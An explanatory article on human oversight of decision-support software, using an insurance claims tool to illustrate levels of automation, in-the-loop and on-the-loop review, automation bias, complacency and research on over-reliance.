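# Dividing control between people and AI in decision-support software: automation, confirmation and override

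## Decision-support software and the people who use it

Decision-support software takes in the facts of a case and produces a recommendation, a score or a warning, which a person uses to make a decision. That person, or the organisation that employs them, is accountable for the result. Some programs only provide information, while others decide routine cases themselves and refer the rest to a person. An organisation can often set up the same program either way.

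A drug-order checker is a familiar example of decision-support software. Inside a hospital's prescribing system, it compares each new order with the patient's recorded allergies and other medicines, and shows a warning if it finds a clash. The doctor can then change the order or go ahead. A credit score condenses a person's borrowing history into a number, which a lender uses to grant or refuse a loan. As Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision, rather than just advice to the lender. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe an image reader for head CT scans that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician interprets the scan and decides on treatment,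 and a senior radiologist audits those decisions.

### What the designers have to specify

Before anyone builds or buys such a system, someone has to write down what it must do. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need along with its constraints (limits imposed from outside) and its conditions (the circumstances in which it applies). Requirements engineering is the disciplined work of finding, writing and managing these statements. According to the International Requirements Engineering Board's *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology*, the goal of requirements engineering is to understand what stakeholders want and to reduce the risk of delivering a system that fails them. Stakeholders include anyone the system affects, such as a patient or loan applicant who never uses the software.

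A good requirement is also verifiable, which means someone can check whether the finished system meets it. "A person shall oversee the software" is not verifiable, because nobody could design a test for it. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes human oversight as an underdeveloped category of requirement, and argues that keeping people in authority requires explicit decision rights, escalation routes and the ability to override.

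Suppose an insurer uses a tool that reads each claim, the policy and the attached documents, and recommends paying or refusing. The tool handles 1,000 claims a day. Having a reviewer check a claim costs $20. A wrong decision costs $400, whether the insurer pays a claim that the policy does not cover or refuses one that it does. This single figure is a simplification because it leaves out losses the insurer does not bear, such as those of a family wrongly refused money for a flooded kitchen. Reviewing every claim would cost $20,000 a day, as much as 50 wrong decisions. In the terms that Baum and Laux take from the EU's AI Act, the software company that built the tool is its provider and the insurer is its deployer.

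The insurer and the software company have four things to specify:

- the degree of automation: how much of the task the tool does, counting both the stages it covers and how far it acts alone in each
- confirmation: the points at which the tool waits for a person's approval before going on
- override: how a person can reject, change, reverse or halt what the tool recommends or does
- responsibility: who answers for the result

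Automation, confirmation and override are closely linked. Suppose that at first the tool only recommends, and a reviewer approves every decision before a letter goes out. Overriding the tool is then trivial, because the reviewer just picks the other button and has nothing to undo. The reviewer, who has seen the file, is also responsible for the decision.

When an insurer lets its decision-support tool pay claims under $500 by itself, it also removes the confirmation step for those claims. Overriding one now means stopping a payment before it leaves the bank or asking a customer for money back, so somebody has to build in a delay or create a recovery procedure. Responsibility shifts too, because reviewers can't fairly answer for claims they never saw. The obvious person to take it on is the manager who chose the $500 limit, who will need figures on how small claims are turning out that nobody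 had to collect before.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writers usually classify these arrangements by the person's role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common definitions: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Baum and Laux point out that computer scientists apply "human in the loop" both to someone labelling training examples for a learning system and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation.

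Baum and Laux propose a causal test for whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions without them by default, but they can prevent, change or override one. Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch.

Requiring approval and allowing a veto can look almost identical on a screen, and a well-known scale of levels of automation puts them one step apart. But when the reviewer is away, claims pile up under an approval rule and go out unreviewed under a veto rule.

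The test applies to a decision process, so one person can hold both positions. A reviewer at the insurer might be in the loop for refusals, which wait for approval, and on the loop for small payments, which leave at five o'clock unless the reviewer stops them. Being on the loop also covers very different amounts of power, depending on when the person can act:

- Someone who can halt a payment before it leaves can still change the outcome of that claim. Baum and Laux call this synchronous, even if hours pass, because the correction comes before the decision takes effect.
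- Someone who audits last week's claims can only change how the tool treats future ones (asynchronous).
- Someone who lays down beforehand that the tool may never refuse a claim above a certain sum, and revises that rule in the light of results, limits what the tool can decide at all (anticipatory).

A reviewer who approves all 1,000 recommendations a day without reading them is still in the loop, since letters go out only after they approve. But the decisions are exactly those the tool would have made alone, including every error, and the $20,000 the insurer spent has only delayed them. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared and well placed to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. This reviewer has a causal role but does none of this. The arrangement may even do harm if it reassures people. Gaube and colleagues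 warn of an illusion of human control when an organisation gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so.

The approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether a reviewer is checking the tool's recommendations. On a day when the tool made no mistakes, a careful reviewer would approve all 1,000, just as a reviewer who checked nothing would. The approval log does not record what either would have done with a wrong recommendation.

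Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as something a person does from outside the chain of decision. This definition is more open to dispute. They propose definitions rather than survey existing usage, and Gaube and colleagues, who include both of them, count a radiologist correcting an AI-written report for a single patient as real-time oversight. The wording makes little difference to the design of the claims tool. Baum and Laux accept that one person can be both a gate and an overseer. Their practical worry is that someone who runs a process loses some of the distance needed to judge it, so they suggest having another, independent person review the pattern of decisions.

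### Four terms for reliance going wrong

For example, a customer might claim for water damage under a policy that covers burst pipes but excludes slow leaks. If the tool recommends refusal but the plumber's report on page nine of the file states that the pipe burst, the recommendation is wrong.

If the reviewer refuses the claim, that is over-reliance, which means accepting the software's output when it is wrong. If the plumber had instead found a slow leak, the tool would have been right, and a reviewer who paid anyway, perhaps still annoyed by a bad recommendation last week, would have shown under-reliance, which means rejecting the output when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the same definitions, which match what Parasuraman and Riley called the misuse and disuse of automation in 1997. Either error costs the insurer $400, so counting only one is misleading.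 A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all the tool's errors but also overturn all its correct work, which is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that studies must measure both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe results. Automation bias and complacency are explanations of how a person gets to over-reliance.

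Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. In the water-damage case, the reviewer reads page nine, sees the word "burst", and concludes that the tool must have taken it into account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the bias similarly, as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The report cites evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that users act on an automated system's wrong advice and also overlook problems it fails to flag. For example, a claims reviewer who expects the tool to flag forged invoices may stop looking for them.

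Complacency is checking automation less often than its real error rate warrants. A complacent reviewer never opens page nine of a claim file, because the tool has been right all week and sixty other claims are waiting. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

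Complacency and automation bias overlap. Researchers had usually treated them separately, but the 2010 review set out to explain both with a single model of attention. A reviewer who skips page nine because "the tool has read it" fits either description. Complacency differs in that it depends on the tool's error rate and can be present when nothing goes wrong. The reviewer would have been just as complacent if the tool had been right about the pipe, whereas someone who rarely checks a tool that almost never errs is not complacent.

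Over-reliance doesn't always have a psychological cause of this sort. The plumber's handwriting might be hard to read, or the reviewer may not trust the tool at all and still accept its advice to get through the queue. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates trust from reliance because the wish to save time or reduce workload also affects what people do.

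### Fitts's list and Bainbridge's ironies

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is older than decision-support software. In 1951 ten psychologists advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on the future of air traffic control, in a report edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) listed what each side did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and with force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once.

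Designers have often used Fitts's list to give each task to whichever side is better at it, people or machines. Fitts and his colleagues compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build later. Software that marks bleeding on a CT scan, for example, now does work they listed as a human strength. Fitts's group also argued that people are poor monitors and that machines should in general monitor people, but many organisations have since adopted the reverse arrangement. They noted that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control.

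Bainbridge (1983) turned such doubts into a general argument in *Ironies of Automation*. A psychologist writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, she observed that designers see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system, but leave behind whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often the hardest ones, and must take over when something fails. Meanwhile, the routine work that maintained the operator's skill and knowledge has gone. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

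When a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the staff, the staff have no clear basis for judging those decisions. Bainbridge called monitoring of this kind "an impossible task". She also dismissed a standard method for keeping operators alert, making them fill in a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The insurer's reviewer who clicks "approve" 1,000 times can likewise do so without noticing what is being approved.

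Only part of this applies to an insurance office. Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies, which found that people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. She also drew on the fine manual control needed to steady a chemical process. A claims reviewer works through files one at a time and has no process to steady. The argument about knowledge applies better. If the tool pays all the routine claims, newly hired reviewers will see mostly unusual ones and may never learn what an ordinary claim looks like. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) names similar losses where people make the final decision with AI support: over-reliance, weaker awareness of the situation and fading skills.

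Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, might need the greatest spending on training. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The insurer could similarly have reviewers decide a few ordinary claims a day from start to finish, with the tool's recommendation hidden.

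## Setting the degree of automation

The insurer first has to decide how much of the claims work to hand over to the tool. Engineers have described the options as a ladder of levels since *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people could remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Most later writers use the condensed version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below paraphrases that version, with an example from the claims tool at each level.

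| Level | What the software does | Example from the claims tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone | The reviewer works from the paper file |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Pay in full, pay in part, refuse, ask for documents |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Drops "pay in full" because the policy has a cap |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Sends the refusal letter once the reviewer clicks "approve" |
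| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Pays at five o'clock unless the reviewer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays, and lists the payment in a daily report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Pays, and shows the payment to anyone who looks up the claim |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Pays, and reports only payments it scores as unusual |
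| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Pays and refuses, with no report and no way to step in |

Different steps up the ladder change different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees. Between levels 5 and 6, the default changes from waiting for the reviewer's approval to going ahead unless the reviewer objects, which moves the reviewer from "in the loop" to "on the loop". From level 7 upwards, the reviewer can no longer stop the payment, and the levels differ mainly in what the reviewer finds out.

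### Four stages instead of one ladder

The ladder treats a task as one decision, but most of the work on a claim comes before the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level from fully manual to fully automatic:

- acquiring information: collecting the claim form, the policy and the attached documents
- analysing it: working out what happened and which clauses apply
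- selecting a decision: choosing to pay or refuse
- carrying it out: sending the letter and the money

The ten levels fit the decision stage best, so for the other stages designers often make do with "low", "medium" and "high".

Software can also take over a late stage and leave an earlier or later one to people. Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022), in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, report a large survey of German workers in which a substantial part of the automation was at the decision stage while people carried out the actions. In an insurance office, for example, the tool would settle each claim and clerks would type the letters. Niehaus and colleagues warn against jobs that combine high demands with little control. They prefer software that gathers and processes information and assists with the decision.

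### Working through the claims tool

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a design procedure. Designers propose a level of automation for each stage, then consider how it would affect users' mental workload and situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next), and whether it would lead to complacency or loss of skill. After adjusting the levels, they evaluate the proposal again against the software's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

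Suppose the software company proposes that the tool pay every claim under $500 that it finds valid and report the payments afterwards (level 7). For all other claims, the reviewer would get a half-page summary and a verdict to approve (level 5). The tool would pay 550 of the 1,000 claims a day on its own.

On workload the proposal does well. Reviewers check 450 claims a day instead of 1,000, and the insurer saves $11,000.

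Situation awareness is worse when the reviewer sees only a summary. In the water-damage case, a reviewer given half a page would never see the plumber's report on page nine and would have nothing to check the verdict against. The designers can fix this by lowering the level of automation in the analysis stage. The tool would still match facts to policy clauses, but it would show the page behind each finding and list any documents that count against it.

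The designers can expect some complacency, because most of the 450 verdicts will be right, but nobody can calculate how much from the design. They can plan to measure the catch rate, the share of the tool's errors that reviewers notice and correct. Loss of skill is easier to foresee, because the tool would take over 550 easy claims a day. The insurer can keep back a few of these for reviewers to practise on, at $20 each.

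The next factor is reliability. If a trial on old claims shows that 2% of the small payments are wrong, the tool will make 11 wrong payments a day, which cost $4,400. Reviewing all 550 payments would cost $11,000, so review would lose money even if the reviewers caught every error. If 6% are wrong, the 33 errors cost $13,200, and review saves money only if reviewers catch more than five in six of them.

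The $400 figure leaves out what a wrongly refused family loses, so the insurer decides to keep a person involved in every refusal. The cost of errors is also a reason to move small payments down from level 7 to level 6. Holding them until five o'clock makes the customer wait a few hours, but stopping a payment is much easier than recovering one. However, level 6 only adds a delay unless somebody is assigned to review the 550 held payments.

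The resulting profile looks like this:

| Stage | Degree | What the tool does | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | Collects and reads all the documents | Opens the originals when in doubt |
| Analysing it | Medium | Matches facts to clauses, with page references and contrary evidence | Judges what the evidence shows |
| Selecting a decision: small payments | High (level 6) | Decides to pay | Can stop the payment until five o'clock |
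| Selecting a decision: refusals and larger payments | Medium (level 5) | Recommends | Approves or changes |
| Carrying it out | High | Sends letters and money | Handles complaints and returned payments |

The designers could put numbers only on workload, reliability and cost. The procedure was a reminder to consider situation awareness, but it didn't include a way to decide how much of it to give up to save $11,000 a day. To decide that, they would need to know how quickly people's performance falls as the degree of automation rises.

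### What happens as automation rises

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked one system above another if it worked at a higher level, covered a later stage, or both. This method can't rank some pairs, such as a tool with very thorough analysis but no recommendation and one with light analysis and a recommendation. None of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

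For each experiment Onnasch and colleagues then calculated how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by results. A value of +1 means that each step up in automation brought an increase in the thing they measured, −1 means that each step brought a decrease, and 0 means no consistent relationship. The averages were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
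|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse recovery when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The results for workload and situation awareness were less consistent. In two experiments, people felt that their workload was higher with more automation. Five experiments found that more automation reduced situation awareness, four found no effect, and two found an improvement.

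The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that included this change, the degree of automation correlated +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people stay aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves. They advised keeping people involved in decisions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern, and they found no support for the simple rule that a medium degree of automation is best.

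The −0.90 correlation rests on only two experiments, because the other four didn't measure performance after a failure. Two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both experiments. The correlations are also based on ranks, so they show the direction of a change but not its size, and a drop of one second could produce the same figure as a drop of one minute.

"Failure" meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. For an insurer's claims tool, the equivalent is an outage that leaves 1,000 claims for reviewers who have grown used to help. A wrong recommendation from a working tool did not count as a failure. Onnasch and colleagues counted cases where people followed wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness, and the evidence on that measure was weaker.

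Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at such a failure in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They had 204 students run a simulated air traffic control sector, with about eight aircraft on the map at a time. Half the students had software that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, but they had to judge which pairs would come too close and act themselves. The other half had software that resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the two aircraft up 1,000 feet.

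Thirty conflicts came up over three half-hour sessions. The automation handled 24 correctly and missed the same six in both groups, which made it 80% reliable. Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed. The share of missed conflicts that students resolved did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.14, so a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in seven even if the degree of automation made no difference). But students with the lower degree more often raised false alarms over aircraft that would have passed each other safely.

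A delay of 12.1 seconds can be serious when two aircraft are converging but hardly matters for a payment that sits in a queue until five o'clock. The insurer cares about accuracy, and the experiment doesn't settle that question. The students also met a failure every fifteen minutes on average, which gave them more reason to keep watching than reviewers have with a tool that is wrong 2% of the time.

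NASA training slides repeat the lumberjack finding and add that transparency can ease the problem by supporting situation awareness. The page references in the claims tool are based on the same idea. The idea is plausible, but Onnasch and colleagues looked for an effect of display design across their 18 experiments and didn't find one, though they thought they had too few experiments to rule it out.

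### The dispute over levels

Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, considered this a serious problem. In their years of realistic simulator studies of process control, they had found that models of this kind predicted little. When they examined those four experiments alongside their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, the pattern disappeared. Routine performance rose with automation among airline pilots, fell among military staff, and showed no trend in the other three experiments. The nuclear operators' situation awareness improved as more of their procedures became automatic.

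However, only one of those five experiments has a figure for performance after a failure. It involved air traffic controllers, and the figure was zero. So the comparison shows only that evidence from skilled workers is scarce, not that they are immune.

Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack prediction directly with expert operators in a full-scope plant simulator and reported no trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation, the measures and the results weakened that conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that the critique had misrepresented their work on one point, and they stood by their doubts.

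*Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) also gives a fairly favourable picture of automation in a complex control setting. People felt that their workload was lower as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. A middle level brought much of the benefit, possibly at a lower cost.

None of this research covers reading case files in an office. A claims reviewer is an experienced professional, like the plant operators, but works alone on many similar items, which is closer to the laboratory tasks. The insurer should probably treat the trade-off as a risk and check for it in its own data. It has no basis for copying a figure from either side.

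Some practitioners have given up on levels of automation for simpler reasons. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group that found several airlines had first given their pilots strict definitions of automation levels, then dropped them. Pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many ways, and these combinations can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

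Kaber, who had helped develop the idea of levels, conceded much of this. His paper, which EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes, opened the journal issue that carried Jamieson and Skraaning's first critique. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber accepted that results from single experiments conflict and called for more finely graded models. He defended levels as convenient and as the best that researchers can currently offer designers, and argued that designers should not discard them before something better exists. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep a model that predicts badly. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, was more optimistic than either side, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could address some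 of Kaber's concerns.

Levels of automation have not predicted people's performance well outside the laboratory. They are still convenient for describing what a system does, and the profile of the claims tool uses them only for that purpose.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues object even to using levels descriptively, because a level records who does what but leaves out what people and machines need from each other. Two claims tools could both be at level 5, yet one shows the page behind each finding and asks for help when it can't read the plumber's handwriting, while the other guesses at the handwriting and shows only a verdict. The reviewer can do a proper job only with the first. Johnson and colleagues want designers to start from such dependencies, and have devised tables for listing them.

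This objection seems right, and it explains why the profile needed columns for what the tool and the reviewer each do. But the level is still needed, because someone has to decide whether a payment goes out when the reviewer is off sick.

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. He draws them as two separate axes, so a system can be high on both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets the surgeon cut more precisely than by hand. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, which is appropriate because nobody has time to intervene. Shneiderman also marks out a danger zone of excessive automation, where he places the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, which the designers left out of the pilots' manual. Unlike Johnson and colleagues, he doesn't think designers should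 regard computers as teammates.

The claims tool could move up on both axes at once. Reviewers might search for similar past claims, hold any payment with one click, or tell the tool to send them every claim from a contractor they distrust. These features give reviewers more control without making the tool do less. Someone must still decide whether each payment waits for a person, though, because even a reviewer with excellent controls has no effect on a small payment they never look at.

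### Changing the degree during use

The profile above sets the type and level of automation once, and *What to Automate* (2013) links many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to this practice. The degree can instead vary. In adaptable automation the user changes it, and in adaptive automation the software changes it when a trigger occurs.

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio et al., 2019) describes three kinds of trigger for changing the degree of automation. The software can respond to an event in the task, such as a sudden rise in traffic. It can respond to the person's performance, but highly automated work gives people so little to do that there is not much performance to measure, and by the time performance visibly drops, the person is already impaired. It can also respond to signals from the body.

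Di Flumeri and colleagues built a system that estimated an air traffic controller's vigilance from brain waves and eye movements. When vigilance dropped, it switched the display from high to low automation, so that the controller had to handle more of the traffic by hand. Fourteen professional controllers worked through one realistic scenario with the system on and one with it off. Long stretches of high automation reduced their vigilance, and the switching counteracted this by keeping them more involved. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only fourteen people and two scenarios, and an insurer is unlikely to monitor its reviewers' brain waves.

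Griffiths and colleagues also tested a simpler method, asking people how they felt. Every three minutes the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. For each point that workload rose above a student's own average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation then missed. For fatigue the figure was 1.40. But an experiment by the same group three years earlier had found no effect of workload, and had found that rising trust slowed recovery. In the 2025 experiment, rising trust went with better accuracy. A designer who had based a trigger on the earlier results would have had to change it.

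Even a reliable trigger for changing the degree of automation does not determine whether to raise or lower it. An overloaded person seems to need more automation, but a person who may soon have to intervene seems to need less. In the 2025 experiment these were often the same person, since the students who missed the failures were those under unusual load. Automating more of their work would have reduced their load but moved them closer to the degree of automation at which students recovered more slowly.

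Adaptable automation, in which people set the level of automation themselves, avoids the problem of triggers but has others. Choosing the level adds work when people are busiest, and a complacent reviewer sees no reason to lower it. The people affected may also not notice a change in the level, whether a person or the software made it. If a tool starts making payments by itself while a reviewer thinks it is still waiting for approval, the payments go out unchecked.

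Suppose a storm floods a town and claims triple. The manager raises the limit for automatic payment from $500 to $2,000 to ease the reviewers' workload. But the 2% error rate came from a trial on ordinary claims, and flood claims are unusual. Many depend on whether the water came from the storm or a burst pipe. The storm that increases the workload also makes the system less reliable, so raising the limit is dangerous. The insurer could set a ceiling that no manager can exceed alone, show the current limit on every reviewer's screen, and have the limit return to $500 after a few days unless someone renews the increase.

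### Scales for AI agents

Newer scales describe AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps, using tools such as e-mail and databases. Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). It has five levels, and each takes its name from the role left to the user:

1. Operator: the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together, and either can take over.
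3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent works alone, and turns to the user when it gets stuck or reaches a risky step.
5. Observer: the user can watch and press an emergency stop.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent can still run at level 1. Sheridan and Verplank's scale also allows this. The main difference is that Sheridan and Verplank's scale applies to a single decision and Feng's to a whole job, so "approve" has a different meaning on each. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the reviewer approves every decision. On Feng's scale, an approver sees only the steps that the agent, or whoever configured it, considers risky. An insurer that writes "the reviewer acts as approver" into a contract could end up with either arrangement.

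Both scales rank automation in a single order, so the objections to levels apply to the newer one too. The four stages are also harder to apply to agents. The claims tool only reads the file, so highly automating the information-acquisition stage does little harm. An agent that finds page nine illegible might e-mail the plumber or order a $300 inspection of the kitchen. It would still be acquiring information, but it would also have disclosed a customer's claim or spent the insurer's money before anyone had decided anything. The insurer would have to set a separate level for each kind of step that has effects outside the file.

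## Why people over-rely on automated advice

The insurer's reviewers must approve every refusal, but that protects customers only if the reviewers notice when the tool is wrong. Experiments since the early 1990s have found that people who work with good automation often miss its mistakes, and that expertise only partly prevents this.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains over-reliance in terms of attention. A claims reviewer, for example, has a queue to clear, so time spent checking one claim is taken from other work. In the first week, the reviewer reads every page and finds that the tool was almost always right. The reviewer's attention then drifts to work where it seems to do more good, and the reviewer opens fewer files. Nearly always, nothing bad follows, because the tool was right about those files too, so skipping checks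 seems sensible and the reviewer skips more of them. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, the strength of this tendency depends on the person, the workload, and how reliable and consistent the automation is.

People who over-rely on a tool seldom learn from the errors they miss, because they usually don't see the consequences. A family whose claim is wrongly refused may give up, or may appeal months later to a different department. Suppose a reviewer handles 250 claims a week and the tool is wrong about five of them, or 2%. If the reviewer reads one file in five properly, they can expect to find one of the five errors. They then know of one error in 250 claims, or 0.4%, which is a fifth of the true rate. That seems to justify reading fewer files, after which they will find even fewer errors.

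The model also covers a reviewer who has already accepted the verdict, then opens page nine and reads it without taking it in. A log of opened documents would record this as a check.

Alberdi et al. argue that these effects may come from complex reasoning under uncertainty, which depends on the case, the person's skill and the software's design, and that "complacency" is often the wrong diagnosis. The insurer's figures give this some support. At a 2% error rate, checking a claim costs more than it saves, so a reviewer who skips some files may be making a reasonable choice. The mistake might be to skip all kinds of claims equally often, when the errors cluster in those with handwritten reports.

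### Steady automation and rare errors

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

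After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, people caught these failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Both results fit the attentional account, since the decline took time to develop and appeared only when other work competed for attention. A reviewer with one file and no queue would probably do well, but few reviewers at insurers work under those conditions.

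*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. This is partly because of the lack of feedback described above, and partly because people give up a search sooner when what they are looking for is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

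For the insurer, this means that final decisions can improve less than the tool does. Suppose reviewers check 450 claims a day, the tool is wrong about 6% of them, and the reviewers catch two-thirds of the 27 errors, so nine get through. The software company then cuts the error rate to 2%, which leaves nine errors, but the reviewers have relaxed and now catch only a third, so six get through. Customers are better off, but errors in the final decisions fell by only one-third, while the tool's errors fell by two-thirds.

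### Omission and commission

Over-reliance produces two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines an omission error as failing to act because the software gave no prompt, and a commission error as following wrong advice despite having contradictory information. Paying on a forged invoice that the tool didn't flag is an omission error, and refusing the water-damage claim despite the plumber's report is a commission error.

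In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Only some of the students had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, whereas students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the gauges contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

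Professional pilots did no better in a related simulator experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. If an insurer asks its reviewers whether they checked the evidence, they may therefore answer sincerely but wrongly.

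The page references in the claims tool offer some protection against commission errors but little against omissions, where nothing on the screen prompts the user to look further. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included more AI errors than a clinic would see.

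### How far expertise protects people

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known test of commission errors among doctors in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

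| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Both columns come from readings with advice, so the table doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. The readings also had no consequences for patients. The system's 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems hospitals use, and it could have distorted the result in either direction. Frequent errors give people more chance to become suspicious, but the radiologists mostly kept trusting the system even though those errors gave them good reason to stop.

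People can also over-rely on language models, which give their advice in fluent prose. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions for three cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Because the cases were written, the physicians could not examine the patient or ask further questions, as they could in practice.

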